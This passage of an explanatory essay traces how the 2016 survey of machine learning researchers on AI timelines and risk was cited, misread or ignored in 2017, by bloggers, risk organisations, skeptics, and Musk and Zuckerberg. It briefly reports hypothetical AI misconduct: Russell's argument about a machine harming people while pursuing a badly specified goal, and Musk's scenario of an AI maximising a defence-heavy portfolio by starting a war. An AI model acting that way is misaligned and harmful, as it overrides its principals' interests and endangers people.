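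Alexander concluded that large minorities or small majorities of experts agreed with the arguments about AI risk and thought them worth investigating, but very few considered the matter an emergency. He compared the experts to people who agree that poor people's necessities matter more than their own luxuries but keep buying luxuries. He allowed that an optimistic reading was also possible, in which the experts think things will probably be fine and everyone can calm down.

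He thanked the authors for their diligence, then added that the lead author was his girlfriend and joked that this hadn't biased his praise. Disclosing this at the start would have served readers better. The relationship is a reason to discount his compliments, but it doesn't explain his errors, which go in both directions and seem more likely to come from haste.

| What Alexander wrote | What Grace and colleagues reported | Effect of the difference |
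|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of full automation of labor by 2037 | 10% chance within 20 years | Doubles the chance of early automation |
| AI writes a best-seller in 26 years | 33 years | Brings the date forward |
| "More or less neutral" outcome: 40% | 20% | Makes respondents look more indifferent |
| Half of experts see at least a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years | An average probability of 10% within nine years | Turns an average into the view of half the field |
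| 40% think a sudden explosion to vastly superhuman AI more likely than not | Middle half of answers for two years after HLMI: 1% to 25% | Greatly enlarges the group expecting an explosion |

The first slip probably came from copying the 20 in "20 years" as a percentage. Alexander seems to have arrived at 40% for a neutral outcome by subtracting the other four medians, which add up to 60%, from 100%, although medians don't have to add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues left the neutral median out of the main text of the paper, but their supplementary table gives it as 20%.

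That mistake hid a problem in Alexander's comparison of the new figures with those from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's earlier survey. In that survey, the full sample gave existential catastrophe an 18% chance, and a subgroup of leading AI researchers gave it 8%. Each group's figures for all outcomes add up to exactly 100%, so they are evidently means. A few very worried people can raise a mean a lot while hardly moving a median, so the apparent fall from 8% to the 2016 median of 5% may not reflect any change of opinion. By not accounting for this, Alexander probably made the 2016 respondents look less worried than they were, which hurt his own side of the argument.

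He also made fun of the respondents for ranking AI research, at 80 years, as harder to automate than anything else on the list. Grace explained in her post that the forecast for the occupation "AI researcher" came from the question format that produced later dates, whereas "math research" was a narrow task from a different set of questions. The difference between the two forecasts therefore partly reflects the question format.

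### The 14% estimate

Towards the end of his discussion of risk, Alexander estimated how many experts believed that AI might arrive soon, become superintelligent and turn out hostile. He took 50% as the share who saw at least a one-in-ten chance of above-human AI within ten years, 40% as the share who thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% as the share who accepted Russell's argument. Then he multiplied:

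0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.14

He presented the result as a rough estimate from naive multiplication and said he lacked the individual answers needed to check it. But two of the three inputs are wrong, and the third is less precise than it appears.

The 50% comes from the aggregate forecast, which is an average of probabilities. Suppose one researcher in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the other nine give it no chance. The average is 10%, but only a tenth of the group sees a chance of 10% or more. The real answers were skewed in the same direction. Among respondents asked about ten years, the median probability of HLMI was 1%. Among those asked when HLMI would become 10% likely, the median answer was 15 years. So the share Alexander wanted was almost certainly below half in both groups. Those medians weren't in the paper, and he had some reason to complain that it used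 "some complicated statistical construct" instead, although the paper did label it a mean.

Alexander got the 40% by adding the 12% and 17% of respondents who thought the argument for an intelligence explosion probably correct to half of the 21% who rated it about even. But respondents could think the argument broadly correct without expecting AI to become vastly superhuman in a sudden jump. When asked how likely such a jump was within two years of HLMI, three quarters of respondents gave a probability of 25% or less. Alexander kept the 40% but noted the discrepancy later in the article. He wondered whether researchers found the argument sound but doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, or didn't know what the term meant.

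The 70% figure is summed correctly, but 31 of those 70 percentage points come from respondents who called the problem only "moderately important". "Hostile" is Alexander's word, whereas Russell described a machine that causes harm while doing what it was told. A respondent could agree that this is a problem without thinking disaster is likely.

Multiplying also assumes that the three beliefs are independent, so that someone who expects AI soon is as likely as anyone else to accept Russell's argument. With shares of 50%, 40% and 70%, anywhere from zero to 40% of respondents could hold all three beliefs. Alexander acknowledged that the beliefs might be correlated "in some perverse way". If they are independent, replacing the 40% with a still generous 25% lowers the product to about 9%.

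This matters because he compared the 14% with the 5% of respondents who ranked Russell's problem among the most important in the field, and concluded that only a third of the people who ought to be alarmed were. (This 5% is a share of respondents, not the median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.) The shortfall is much smaller against 9%, and nobody knows whether the 5% were in the group he had constructed. His broader puzzle doesn't depend on the multiplication. Most respondents accepted that there was a problem, yet most rated work on it as less valuable than other work.

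### Peter McCluskey's two posts

Peter McCluskey wrote about the survey a week before Alexander, in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, posted on his blog Bayesian Investor on 1 June 2017. He asked how machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people for 75 years without being able to do every job. He considered jobs that consist mostly of status, like being queen of England, and jobs that the law protects, like pumping petrol in New Jersey, but doubted that machine learning researchers had thought of those. He suspected instead that the respondents were telling people what they wanted to hear, since funders would like AI to solve problems within a researcher's career and voters would like to keep their jobs until they retire.

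The survey contains no evidence about motives, and the gap may have a more ordinary explanation. Respondents thought about particular jobs before they reached the question about all occupations, which may have made full automation feel further off. McCluskey's response to the gap was sounder than his explanation of it. Confusion among the experts gave him a reason to take both very early and very late dates more seriously, so he widened his own 90% range for human-level AI from between 10 and 300 years to between 8 and 400. These are subjective years, as experienced by the fastest simulated human minds, so he expected far fewer than 400 calendar years to pass.

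He returned to the survey on 4 July, citing Alexander's article. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) starts from the 5% and asks why people who report such a risk are so divided on whether to work on it. McCluskey offered several explanations and gave rough weights to two. He thought 10% or 20% of the puzzle might be explained by some respondents having something much milder than extinction in mind. Another 30% to 60% might be explained by a belief that the risks will be easier to handle later, once researchers understand AI better and have better tools for inspecting neural networks.

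In one of his explanations, McCluskey imagines a researcher who believes in a 5% risk of extinction, sees a 0.01% chance of being able to prevent it, and expects a 50% chance of losing their job by trying. Trying would reduce the risk to humanity by 0.05 × 0.0001, or five in a million, for an expected loss of half a job. The researcher would have to value humanity at least 100,000 times as much as the job for this to be worthwhile. McCluskey thought people *should* value humanity more highly than that, but wouldn't be surprised if they didn't.

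He also considered fatalism, reluctance to look weird, and the common habit of ignoring anything more than a decade or two away. He made it fairly clear that his weights were guesses. He used the survey to test at least one idea, that researchers were simply confident of solving the problem. If they were, they would probably call it easy, but only 26% rated it as easier than other problems in the field. None of the explanations reassured him, and he wrote that the most promising ones sounded like "Trust me, I know what I'm doing".

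### What the risk organisations published

Routine publications from that summer suggest that the organisations devoted to AI risk made less of the 5% than the bloggers did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, mentioned the survey in three newsletters. Bensinger (2017), in *June 2017 Newsletter*, listed the paper with links to two news reports but gave no figures. One of the reports, from MIT Technology Review, contained the mistaken claim about Go. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), published on 25 July, linked to Grace's two June posts, and its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to two more that AI Impacts had published in September. Grace worked for MIRI, and the links appeared among its research updates, so these were mostly notices of a colleague's work.

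The Future of Humanity Institute also employed some of the survey's authors. Its *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* gave the 50% chance within 45 years but left out the 5% figure. It stressed "significant uncertainty" and warned that expert surveys are not necessarily accurate forecasts, though they do reflect the current state of opinion.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and nuclear weapons and had helped to fund the survey, reposted that update on 6 July. Its main coverage was an interview with Grace on 26 June. *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (Davey, 2017) wrongly dated the survey to 2015, as InsideHook did, and said researchers saw a 50% chance of AI outcompeting humans "in almost everything" by 2060. The survey's definition specified every task, so "almost" understates what the forecast required. But the article also reported that a very similar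 question had produced a date 75 years later, and that individual answers varied so much that it was difficult to rule anything out. Few newspapers reported as much so briefly. The article too omitted the 5%, and most of it covered Grace's historical research, which had led her to think that sudden jumps in technology are rare and shouldn't be the default expectation.

*FLI June, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) promoted the interview but included none of the survey's figures. *FLI July, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) carried an op-ed on regulating AI and Musk's warning that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation, but nothing about the survey.

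The institute had also polled people at its own conferences about when human-level AI would arrive. Those polls had different respondents and questions, so citing a date from one of them does not count as citing the 2016 survey. The same distinction applies to *Life 3.0*, the book that the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark published that August.

Two people close to the Future of Life Institute gave a reason not to rely heavily on surveys like this one. In the institute's podcast of 31 July, *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), the host asked how far people can rely on experts' estimates of the odds of extinction. Nobody named the 2016 survey. Critch, a researcher on leave from MIRI, replied that an expert in AI isn't necessarily an expert in reasoning about extinction. He wouldn't count anyone as an expert in such reasoning unless they had spent 60 consecutive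 minutes working through the scenarios on paper. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, said he took expert surveys with "a pretty big grain of salt", having seen people with tremendous knowledge of a subject make terrible predictions about it on Metaculus, the forecasting website he ran.

Aguirre also gave the opposing argument, that combining many forecasts usually improves them and that even a simple median beats almost every individual. Critch answered that this works when everyone has had time to think, but that the crowd will predictably do badly on a hard question that almost nobody has a job thinking about.

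If Critch is right, the 5% is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Respondents gave it in the middle of a 12-minute questionnaire, and most of them had probably never done his hour of work. The true risk could be far higher or far lower. Risk proponents can still cite the number to show that concern exists within the field, as Grace mainly did. But they contradict themselves if they cite it as a measurement of the danger while telling skeptics that AI researchers haven't thought the matter through.

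Some proponents argued for early action without relying much on expert forecasts. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there was already useful work to do on the problem, rejecting the idea that people should wait because human-level AI is too far off. MIRI quoted his warning that people who hold off will, at best, act too late to help much. MIRI announced the essay in the same newsletter that linked to Grace's September posts, and a reader brought up the survey's question about all occupations in the comments on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI. Neither connection makes the essay a use of the survey, and its case for starting early would be much the same whether the experts' median date were 2040 or 2090.

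## How skeptics used or dismissed the survey

Skeptics could accept the survey's forecasts and take comfort from them, because respondents thought that HLMI was probably decades off and that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Or they could deny that machine learning researchers know when HLMI will arrive or what it will do. But a skeptic who dismisses the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome as guesswork ought to dismiss the forecast that HLMI is decades off too, since both came from the same respondents.

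### Taking comfort from the forecasts

Most of those who presented the survey as reassuring in 2017 were journalists. Several newspapers called the 5% figure low, and Nature World News added that respondents "believe humans will still be present to deal with AI issues", although respondents were not asked about this. No prominent skeptic is known to have based an argument on the survey that year, but its results would have supported a better argument than the newspapers made.

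The results most useful to skeptics concern the job of AI researcher, because an intelligence explosion depends on AI doing AI research. On its results page, AI Impacts gives the median chance that machines could do the job as 0% within 10 years, 1% within 20 and 10% within 50. When respondents were instead given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years. So the typical respondent thought that machines probably couldn't start an intelligence explosion before the 2060s. A skeptic could add that the median probabilities for good outcomes were well above those for bad ones, and that very few respondents ranked Russell's problem among the most important in the field.

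That AI isn't coming soon is a good answer to anyone who predicted a catastrophe in the 2020s, but a poor one to someone who thinks AI is far away and that preparing for it will take just as long. Scott Alexander complained on Slate Star Codex that popular accounts conflate these positions and dismiss the worry because AI isn't coming soon. He noted that in past research, people who expected AI early were only modestly more likely to think it dangerous.

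The comfort also depends on which question the skeptic picks. The forecasts for AI researchers come from the series about occupations, with its later dates. According to Grace's June post, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation of labor. A skeptic who quotes the second number without the first is choosing the more soothing of two answers that can't both be right. (A proponent who quotes only the first has the same problem.)

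### Doubting the forecasters

That thousandfold gap is also the best argument for ignoring the forecasts, since answers that change so much may reflect the questionnaire more than any knowledge of AI. Grace reported another awkward result, which the paper left out. More than half of respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, although their dates were far apart, presumably because they had rarely discussed their forecasts with each other.

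People who made this kind of criticism in 2017 weren't necessarily skeptical about the danger. Peter McCluskey, who called the results "bizarre" on Bayesian Investor, was not trying to reassure anyone. Among researchers, Noel Sharkey went furthest, saying that forecasts more than ten years out are pure speculation. Applied strictly, his rule would exclude the 45-year and 120-year forecasts, along with any skeptic's assurance that HLMI is decades away. It would allow most of the survey's other forecasts, because in the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave 28 of the 32 narrow tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, and people can check those dates.

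Some reporters raised milder doubts. According to AI Impacts, Yahoo warned that predictions about distant technology are often imprecise, and The Register pointed out how much the estimates varied and named particular researchers. AI Impacts' one-line summary of the Register article doesn't give the researchers' names or views, so they can't be counted as skeptics.

MIT Technology Review made a more specific objection, which AI Impacts also summarises. It argued that an estimate of 40 years should arouse suspicion because the forecaster will retire at roughly that point. The forecaster may only mean "after my time", when nobody can embarrass them for being wrong, while the goal still sounds close enough to be worth pursuing.

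The theory fits the survey's headline number uncomfortably well. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for an even chance of HLMI was exactly 40 years. Respondents had been in the field for less than nine years on average, so many could expect to work for another three or four decades.

AI Impacts replied in one bracketed sentence that it did not find evidence for the theory, without explaining what it had looked at. The published results allow a rough check. If people were picking the end of their own careers, senior researchers should have given earlier dates than junior ones, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority didn't predict the date. The answers also varied too much with how the question was asked. Respondents who considered specific occupations first gave a median of 90 years for full automation of labor, 50 years longer than when asked the other way, although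 the wording of a question doesn't affect when someone will retire. The aggregate forecast for people who had studied in North America was 74 years, well past when any of them would retire.

These tests don't rule out that some respondents based their forecasts on career length. Forty years is also a round number, and some people who chose it may have meant only "a long time". But the objection holds only if career length explains the forecasts, and in these tests it explains very little.

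A related suspicion is that forecasts always put human-level AI the same number of years away. An earlier version used a different number. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, quotes a list by Grace of complaints about AI forecasts, including that people are biased towards predicting AI twenty years in the future. A critic who can choose either twenty or forty years will find that many forecasts are close to one of them.

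There is little later evidence on this point. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a follow-up survey in 2019, in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The difference from the 2016 result was not statistically significant. If the predicted date were receding by a year every year, it would have moved back about three years between the surveys. It didn't, but respondents disagree by so many decades that a three-year shift would be hard to detect.

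### Doubting that AI could do everything

Eleni Vasilaki, the Sheffield researcher quoted in Nature World News, accepted that there was growing evidence of machines beating people at complex but specific tasks. She doubted only that versatile AI would come soon, and didn't comment on the forecasters.

The strongest version of this argument is that each program that wins at a game or labels photographs has learned one thing, and a longer list of such programs isn't obviously a step towards a machine that can do any task. Respondents were perhaps closer to this view than the headlines suggested. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance they gave of HLMI within ten years was only 1%. Whether Vasilaki disagreed with them depends on what she meant by "soon", and she doesn't say in the quotation whether versatile AI would be dangerous.

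The 6 June post for Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project is a much more complete rejection. The blogger claimed that computers of the present kind will never be capable of poetry, philosophy, compassion, psychological advice, mourning or understanding mathematics. The post argued that people who expect AI to surpass humans at everything have no argument except that AI keeps getting better. According to the blogger, it gets better mostly because computers are faster and data more plentiful, but the machines remain the same "limited and deterministic" kind, so progress will sooner or later run into the limits of the theories behind them.

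Some of the blogger's examples fall outside the survey's definition of HLMI, which covers only the tasks of human workers, so a machine that can't mourn could still qualify. Mathematics does count, and respondents also thought it hard for machines, but unlike the blogger they thought it possible. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they gave machines an even chance of routinely proving publishable theorems within 50 years, longer than for any other narrow task.

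The survey also has evidence on the claim about speed and data, in a set of questions that the press ignored. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade under different conditions. The median answer was 50% less if computing costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, 40% less with half as much effort on training datasets, and 50% less with half as much progress in algorithms. Between 59 and 71 people answered each question. So respondents thought hardware and data had mattered a great deal, but that progress in algorithms had mattered about as much as cheaper computing.

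That weakens the blogger's account of past progress but doesn't settle the main question. Better algorithms won't change the mind of someone who believes that no digital computer could ever understand mathematics. But this belief is a philosophical claim about computation, and the blogger mostly asserts it. To argue for it, the blogger would have to explain which tasks a machine must fail at if it lacks understanding, and why faster computers and better methods couldn't make up for that lack.

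### What respondents thought people had misunderstood

Skeptics could have found more support in the answers about misunderstandings of AI research, which Grace published on 25 September 2017. Most of the 118 people who answered thought that such misunderstandings largely explained people's concerns about future risks from AI. One person sorted the 74 written descriptions into categories and another checked the result. The commonest were:

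| Misunderstanding | Times mentioned | Share of the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away general AI is at the current rate | 13 | 18% |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 | 15% |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 | 14% |
| Underestimating the distance to generality and open-ended tasks | 9 | 12% |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 | 9% |
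| Taking too much from fiction | 7 | 9% |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 | 8% |

All the counts add up to 102, so some answers must fall into more than one category. Grace suspected that the three categories about distance and the state of the art amount to a single view. In her rough summary, people with this view think the public sees a few impressive examples, which are actually a large part of what AI can do. They think current systems often fail at slight variations and need very well specified problems. They conclude that human-level AI must be extremely far away, since nobody knows how to make a general system.

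Those three categories have 32 mentions in total, so at most 43% of the people who described a misunderstanding held some form of this view, which is close to Vasilaki's. Grace took the view seriously. She wrote that it would be "truly shocking" if she were right and machine learning researchers were wrong about the state of their own field, and she tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought.

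But she also doubted that the respondents had correctly identified their disagreement with the worriers. Her impression was that AI researchers often think nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, so they assume anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. If she was right, many of the complaints that dangerous AI was far off were aimed at a belief the worriers didn't hold.

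The question was also very broad. "People's concerns" covered both Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals and, in Grace's example, reporters' concerns about killer sex robots. The complaint about sentience applies to some newspaper stories but not to Russell's argument, which begins by setting consciousness aside. But Grace thought the comments about unemployment and sudden events, and some of those about conflict with AI, were probably aimed at people like her. These troubled her less because they concerned AI's effects on society, and the relevant social scientists hadn't settled those questions either.

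A few of the misunderstandings that respondents named were the opposite of needless fear. Two respondents thought that people overestimate how far away strong AI is, and two thought that people underestimate systemic social risks.

Someone can think that the public worries about AI for bad reasons and still think that there is something to worry about. Grace said that the answers didn't imply that respondents were unconcerned, and their answers about Russell's problem suggest that many were concerned. A skeptic can therefore cite the autumn results as evidence that researchers had a low opinion of the public debate, but not as evidence that they thought AI was safe.

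### Well-known skeptics and the polls they used

The record doesn't show that the best-known skeptics of 2017 drew on the survey, though it was the largest recent source of expert timeline estimates and they were arguing that AI was further off than people feared. In April 2017, seven weeks before the preprint came out, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, was already telling The Wall Street Journal that machines were decades away from matching human intelligence (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching the Human Brain*).

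Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run a large AI laboratory at MIT, doesn't mention the survey in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which he published on 7 September 2017, more than three months after the survey became public. He begins by attacking a MarketWatch story's claim that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years.

Brooks based his argument on what machines could do and did not appeal to expert opinion. In one of his examples, a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, and others assume that this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption but had none of this knowledge. Brooks argued that people credit such a program with the competence a human would need for the task, and so conclude that general AI must be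 near. He thought general AI was possible in principle but much further off than many pundits supposed.

He also argues that new technology spreads slowly, because factories and vehicles last for decades. This doesn't count against the survey's dates, which concern feasibility rather than adoption. His warning against extrapolating recent progress is more relevant. Sixty-seven percent of respondents said progress in machine learning had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first. Brooks would presumably have agreed that there had been some speedup, but he regards the success of deep learning as an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and sees no law governing how often such events happen.

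Brooks disagreed with most respondents, who thought that Russell had identified a real problem in misaligned values. Brooks thought it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to subvert human society and yet not understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell's argument allows the machine to understand this and requires only that its goal give it no reason to care. The survey would have been an awkward source for Brooks on this point, but there's no evidence that this is why he left it out.

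Brooks praised Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, for an article in The New York Times on 1 September 2017 arguing against the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Brooks did not connect the article with the survey when he described it. Etzioni had run his own poll in March 2016, asking 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Brooks was one of the 80 who replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in September 2016 under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

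His question was about dates, however, and the Fellows had to choose one answer. Someone who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would someone who gave it no chance. The typical respondent to the 2016 survey could have ticked the same box and still put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. The two polls therefore conflict less than the headline suggests.

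AI Impacts' list of coverage does not connect Andrew Ng with the survey. He may still have cited it, but claiming that he did would require evidence.

Toby Walsh came closest to using an expert survey to reassure, but the survey was his own. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, compared the answers of 301 experts in AI and robotics with those of 548 readers of the news site The Conversation. He finished collecting answers in February 2017 and published in June. The paper cites Etzioni's poll and the earlier one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but not the 2016 survey.

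Walsh had a specific complaint about Müller and Bostrom's sample. The largest group in it, 72 of 170 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and he thought that people who work on building such a thing would be predisposed to expect it early. His own experts did give later dates, and the public's were much earlier:

| Chance of HLMI, by Walsh's definition | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
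|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which is easier to meet than the one in the 2016 survey. His experts look somewhat more cautious than Grace's respondents because they gave similar dates for an easier milestone.

Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that somebody should dampen expectations about the pace of progress. This is a stronger argument for reassurance than the one in the newspapers, because it compares experts' forecasts with the public's and finds a gap of more than two decades. But it is mainly an argument about jobs, and even there it offers limited reassurance. When Walsh asked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, the AI experts picked 31 on average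 and the robotics experts 29, against 36.5 for the public.

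## Musk, Zuckerberg and the expert forecasts

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, was probably the best-known person to respond to the survey in 2017, and he disagreed with it. Seven weeks later, in July, he argued in public with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about whether AI was dangerous. Musk had already said the experts were wrong by then, although it's easy to confuse the two episodes and assume he had expert support in July.

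### Musk's reply to New Scientist

Musk was replying to a New Scientist tweet promoting its story that AI would beat people at everything by 2060. He wrote, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo", adding that 2060 "would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential". Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030* dates his reply to Monday 5 June, while copies on other sites are dated 6 June, presumably because of time zones. According to International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?*, he said in a second tweet that he hoped he was wrong.

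This counts as a citation, since Musk linked to a report of the survey and repeated its main date. But he cited the date to dispute it, and he didn't mention the answers about good and bad outcomes, which would have suited him better. Nothing in the tweet suggests that he had read past the headline, which gave the date without its 50% probability. The range he gave in reply had no probability either.

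Some later readers mistook the survey for support for Musk's view. In an article on Musk's predictions, Fortune (2022) wrote that one of them might still come true, with two years left and "experts supporting the theory of an AI takeover", and then described the 2016 survey. The article also quoted the tweet in which Musk rejected the survey's date.

### What "linear extrapolation" gets wrong

Grace and colleagues got the 2060 date by averaging respondents' own probabilities, not by linear extrapolation. A linear extrapolation assumes that progress will continue at its past rate and calculates when it will reach the goal. Averaging the probabilities required no assumption about the speed of progress, and respondents who expected AI to improve exponentially could have given earlier dates.

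The survey did include a linear extrapolation, but as a separate exercise. AI Impacts took respondents' estimates of how far their own subfields had come and calculated when each would reach human-level performance at the same rate. For example, a subfield that had covered a fifth of the distance in ten years would need another forty. The economist Robin Hanson had used this method before and found that it gave much later dates than asking people directly. So if all the respondents had extrapolated linearly, the date in New Scientist's headline might well have been later.

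Musk could still be right in a weaker sense. People are bad at imagining compounding growth, and some respondents may have pictured the next few decades as a repeat of the last few. The published answers can't rule this out. Most respondents did think that progress had sped up during their careers, but the median career was only six years, so they were mostly comparing short periods.

Exponential improvement in hardware also need not produce exponential progress in AI. The cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in the previous decade, and the survey asked how much less AI progress there would have been if it had fallen by a factor of only 5. Anyone who thought progress was proportional to the computing power a dollar buys should have answered 75%, as stated in the questionnaire. The median answer was 50%. That is close to what one would expect if every doubling of computing power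 produces the same amount of progress, because a factor of 5 is roughly half of a factor of 20 on a logarithmic scale. Exponential improvement in hardware would then produce roughly *linear* progress in AI. This is only suggestive, because 64 people answered and 50% is a tempting round number, but it shows how someone could accept everything Musk believed about hardware and still expect AI to advance steadily.

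Musk asserted that AI was improving exponentially but did not say how much it must improve to reach HLMI. Even if he was right about the exponential, nobody can derive a date without that figure. Suppose that AI's capability, however measured, doubles every five years. If HLMI requires 16 times the capability of 2016, it arrives in 2036, inside Musk's range. If it requires 512 times, it arrives in 2061, the survey's date.

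Hunter-Hart's Inverse article, *Elon Musk Predicts When A.I. Will Completely Surpass Humans*, connected Musk's argument to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose idea of a technological "singularity" also rests on exponential progress.

### How 2040 disappeared

Several outlets shortened Musk's range to its earliest year. Futurism's headline said "by 2030", and so did the opening of the Fox News report, which said computers would outmatch human brains "within just 13 years". Teslarati's headline, *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030*, gave 2030 as the exact year. Fox News and Teslarati both gave the full range further down, but Fox reported Musk's disagreement with the experts without the sentence about exponential progress that explained it.

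Musk had allowed up to 23 years, but the headline writers cut ten of them and dropped his "probably". International Business Times made the opposite mistake, reporting in a headline that Musk thinks "we have 30 years". That would be 2047, seven years after the end of his range.

### Musk's dates against the answers

The table sets his range among the survey's forecasts for HLMI, all counted from 2016.

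| Year | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Aggregate forecast reaches 10% |
| **2030 to 2040** | **Musk: "probably"** |
| 2031 | Median answer for a 10% chance, fixed-probabilities framing |
| 2036 | Median answer is a 10% chance by this year, fixed-years framing |
| 2044 | Aggregate for respondents who studied in China reaches 50% |
| 2046 | Aggregate for respondents who studied in Asia reaches 50% |
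| 2056 | Median answer for a 50% chance, fixed-probabilities framing |
| 2061 | Aggregate forecast reaches 50% |
| 2092 | Aggregate for respondents who studied in the United States reaches 50% |

The typical respondent thought HLMI was unlikely by 2030 and, in either framing, still less likely than not by 2040. Musk called it probable in the same years, so his forecast differed greatly from the typical respondent's.

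But his dates were within the range of expert opinion. International Business Times reported that some respondents had predicted the advances as early as he did, or earlier. Futurism thought the 30-year forecast from respondents who had studied in Asia made Musk look less radical. Both were right. The Asian group's even-chance date is only six years after the end of Musk's range. A skeptic could fairly have used the survey to show that Musk's dates were earlier than those of most machine learning researchers, but not to claim that no serious researcher agreed with him.

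Musk later gave a date outside this range. According to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024), he guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. That is an easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

### The exchange in July

The second episode began on 15 July, when Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk thought robots would do everything better than people, "bar nothing", but he spent most of his answer on a different danger, calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* that he also called it the greatest risk civilisation faces.

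Musk wanted governments to regulate AI before anything went wrong. He argued that companies can't slow down on their own, because a competitor that keeps building will crush them and shareholders will want to know why they stopped. A regulator could make all of them pause until it was satisfied that continuing was safe. When two other governors pressed him for details, he said that government first needed to understand the field better, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*.

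Zuckerberg responded on Sunday 23 July, while taking questions on Facebook Live. A viewer who had seen an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear asked what Zuckerberg thought. He answered that he was "really optimistic" and didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he called "pretty irresponsible". International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quotes his argument that AI was already helping to diagnose disease and could prevent deaths in car accidents, so anyone arguing against it was arguing against safer cars and better medicine. He agreed that people needed to be careful about what they built and how they used it, but found calls to slow down "really questionable".

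On 25 July Musk tweeted that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) reported that somebody then suggested Musk write a blog post with very strong arguments to win over the skeptics. Musk could have cited the survey, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, but he replied that a movie on the subject was coming soon.

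Zuckerberg posted again that evening. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, noted that Zuckerberg repeated his optimism without naming Musk and mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference.

Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg is known to have mentioned the survey during their July exchange. It does not appear in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, but that is a transcript only of Musk's main answer on AI. It also omits a scenario he described elsewhere in the session, in which an AI told to maximise the value of a portfolio heavy in defence stocks starts a war. GeekWire covered the whole session, which lasted nearly an hour, and reported no reference to the survey either. Musk offered the governors his own exposure to the most advanced AI as evidence. Zuckerberg did not refer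 to the survey in his long answer, and he said he was probably more optimistic than "a lot of folks", which suggests he was not claiming to hold the majority view.

Reporters covering the quarrel also left out the 2016 survey. AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) did not mention it. ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI* (2017) did cite Oxford researchers, but for the claim that 35% of British jobs were at risk within two decades, which comes from other work. Vanian wrote that many AI experts shared Zuckerberg's beliefs and supported this by quoting one of them, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, who had told Wired that "many of us" had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers. Domingos may well have been right about his colleagues, but Vanian could have cited the answers of 352 researchers, which Grace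 and colleagues had published two months earlier.

Musk had known of the survey since June, so he could have had it in mind, but nothing he said in July shows it.

### How well the survey fits each man's position

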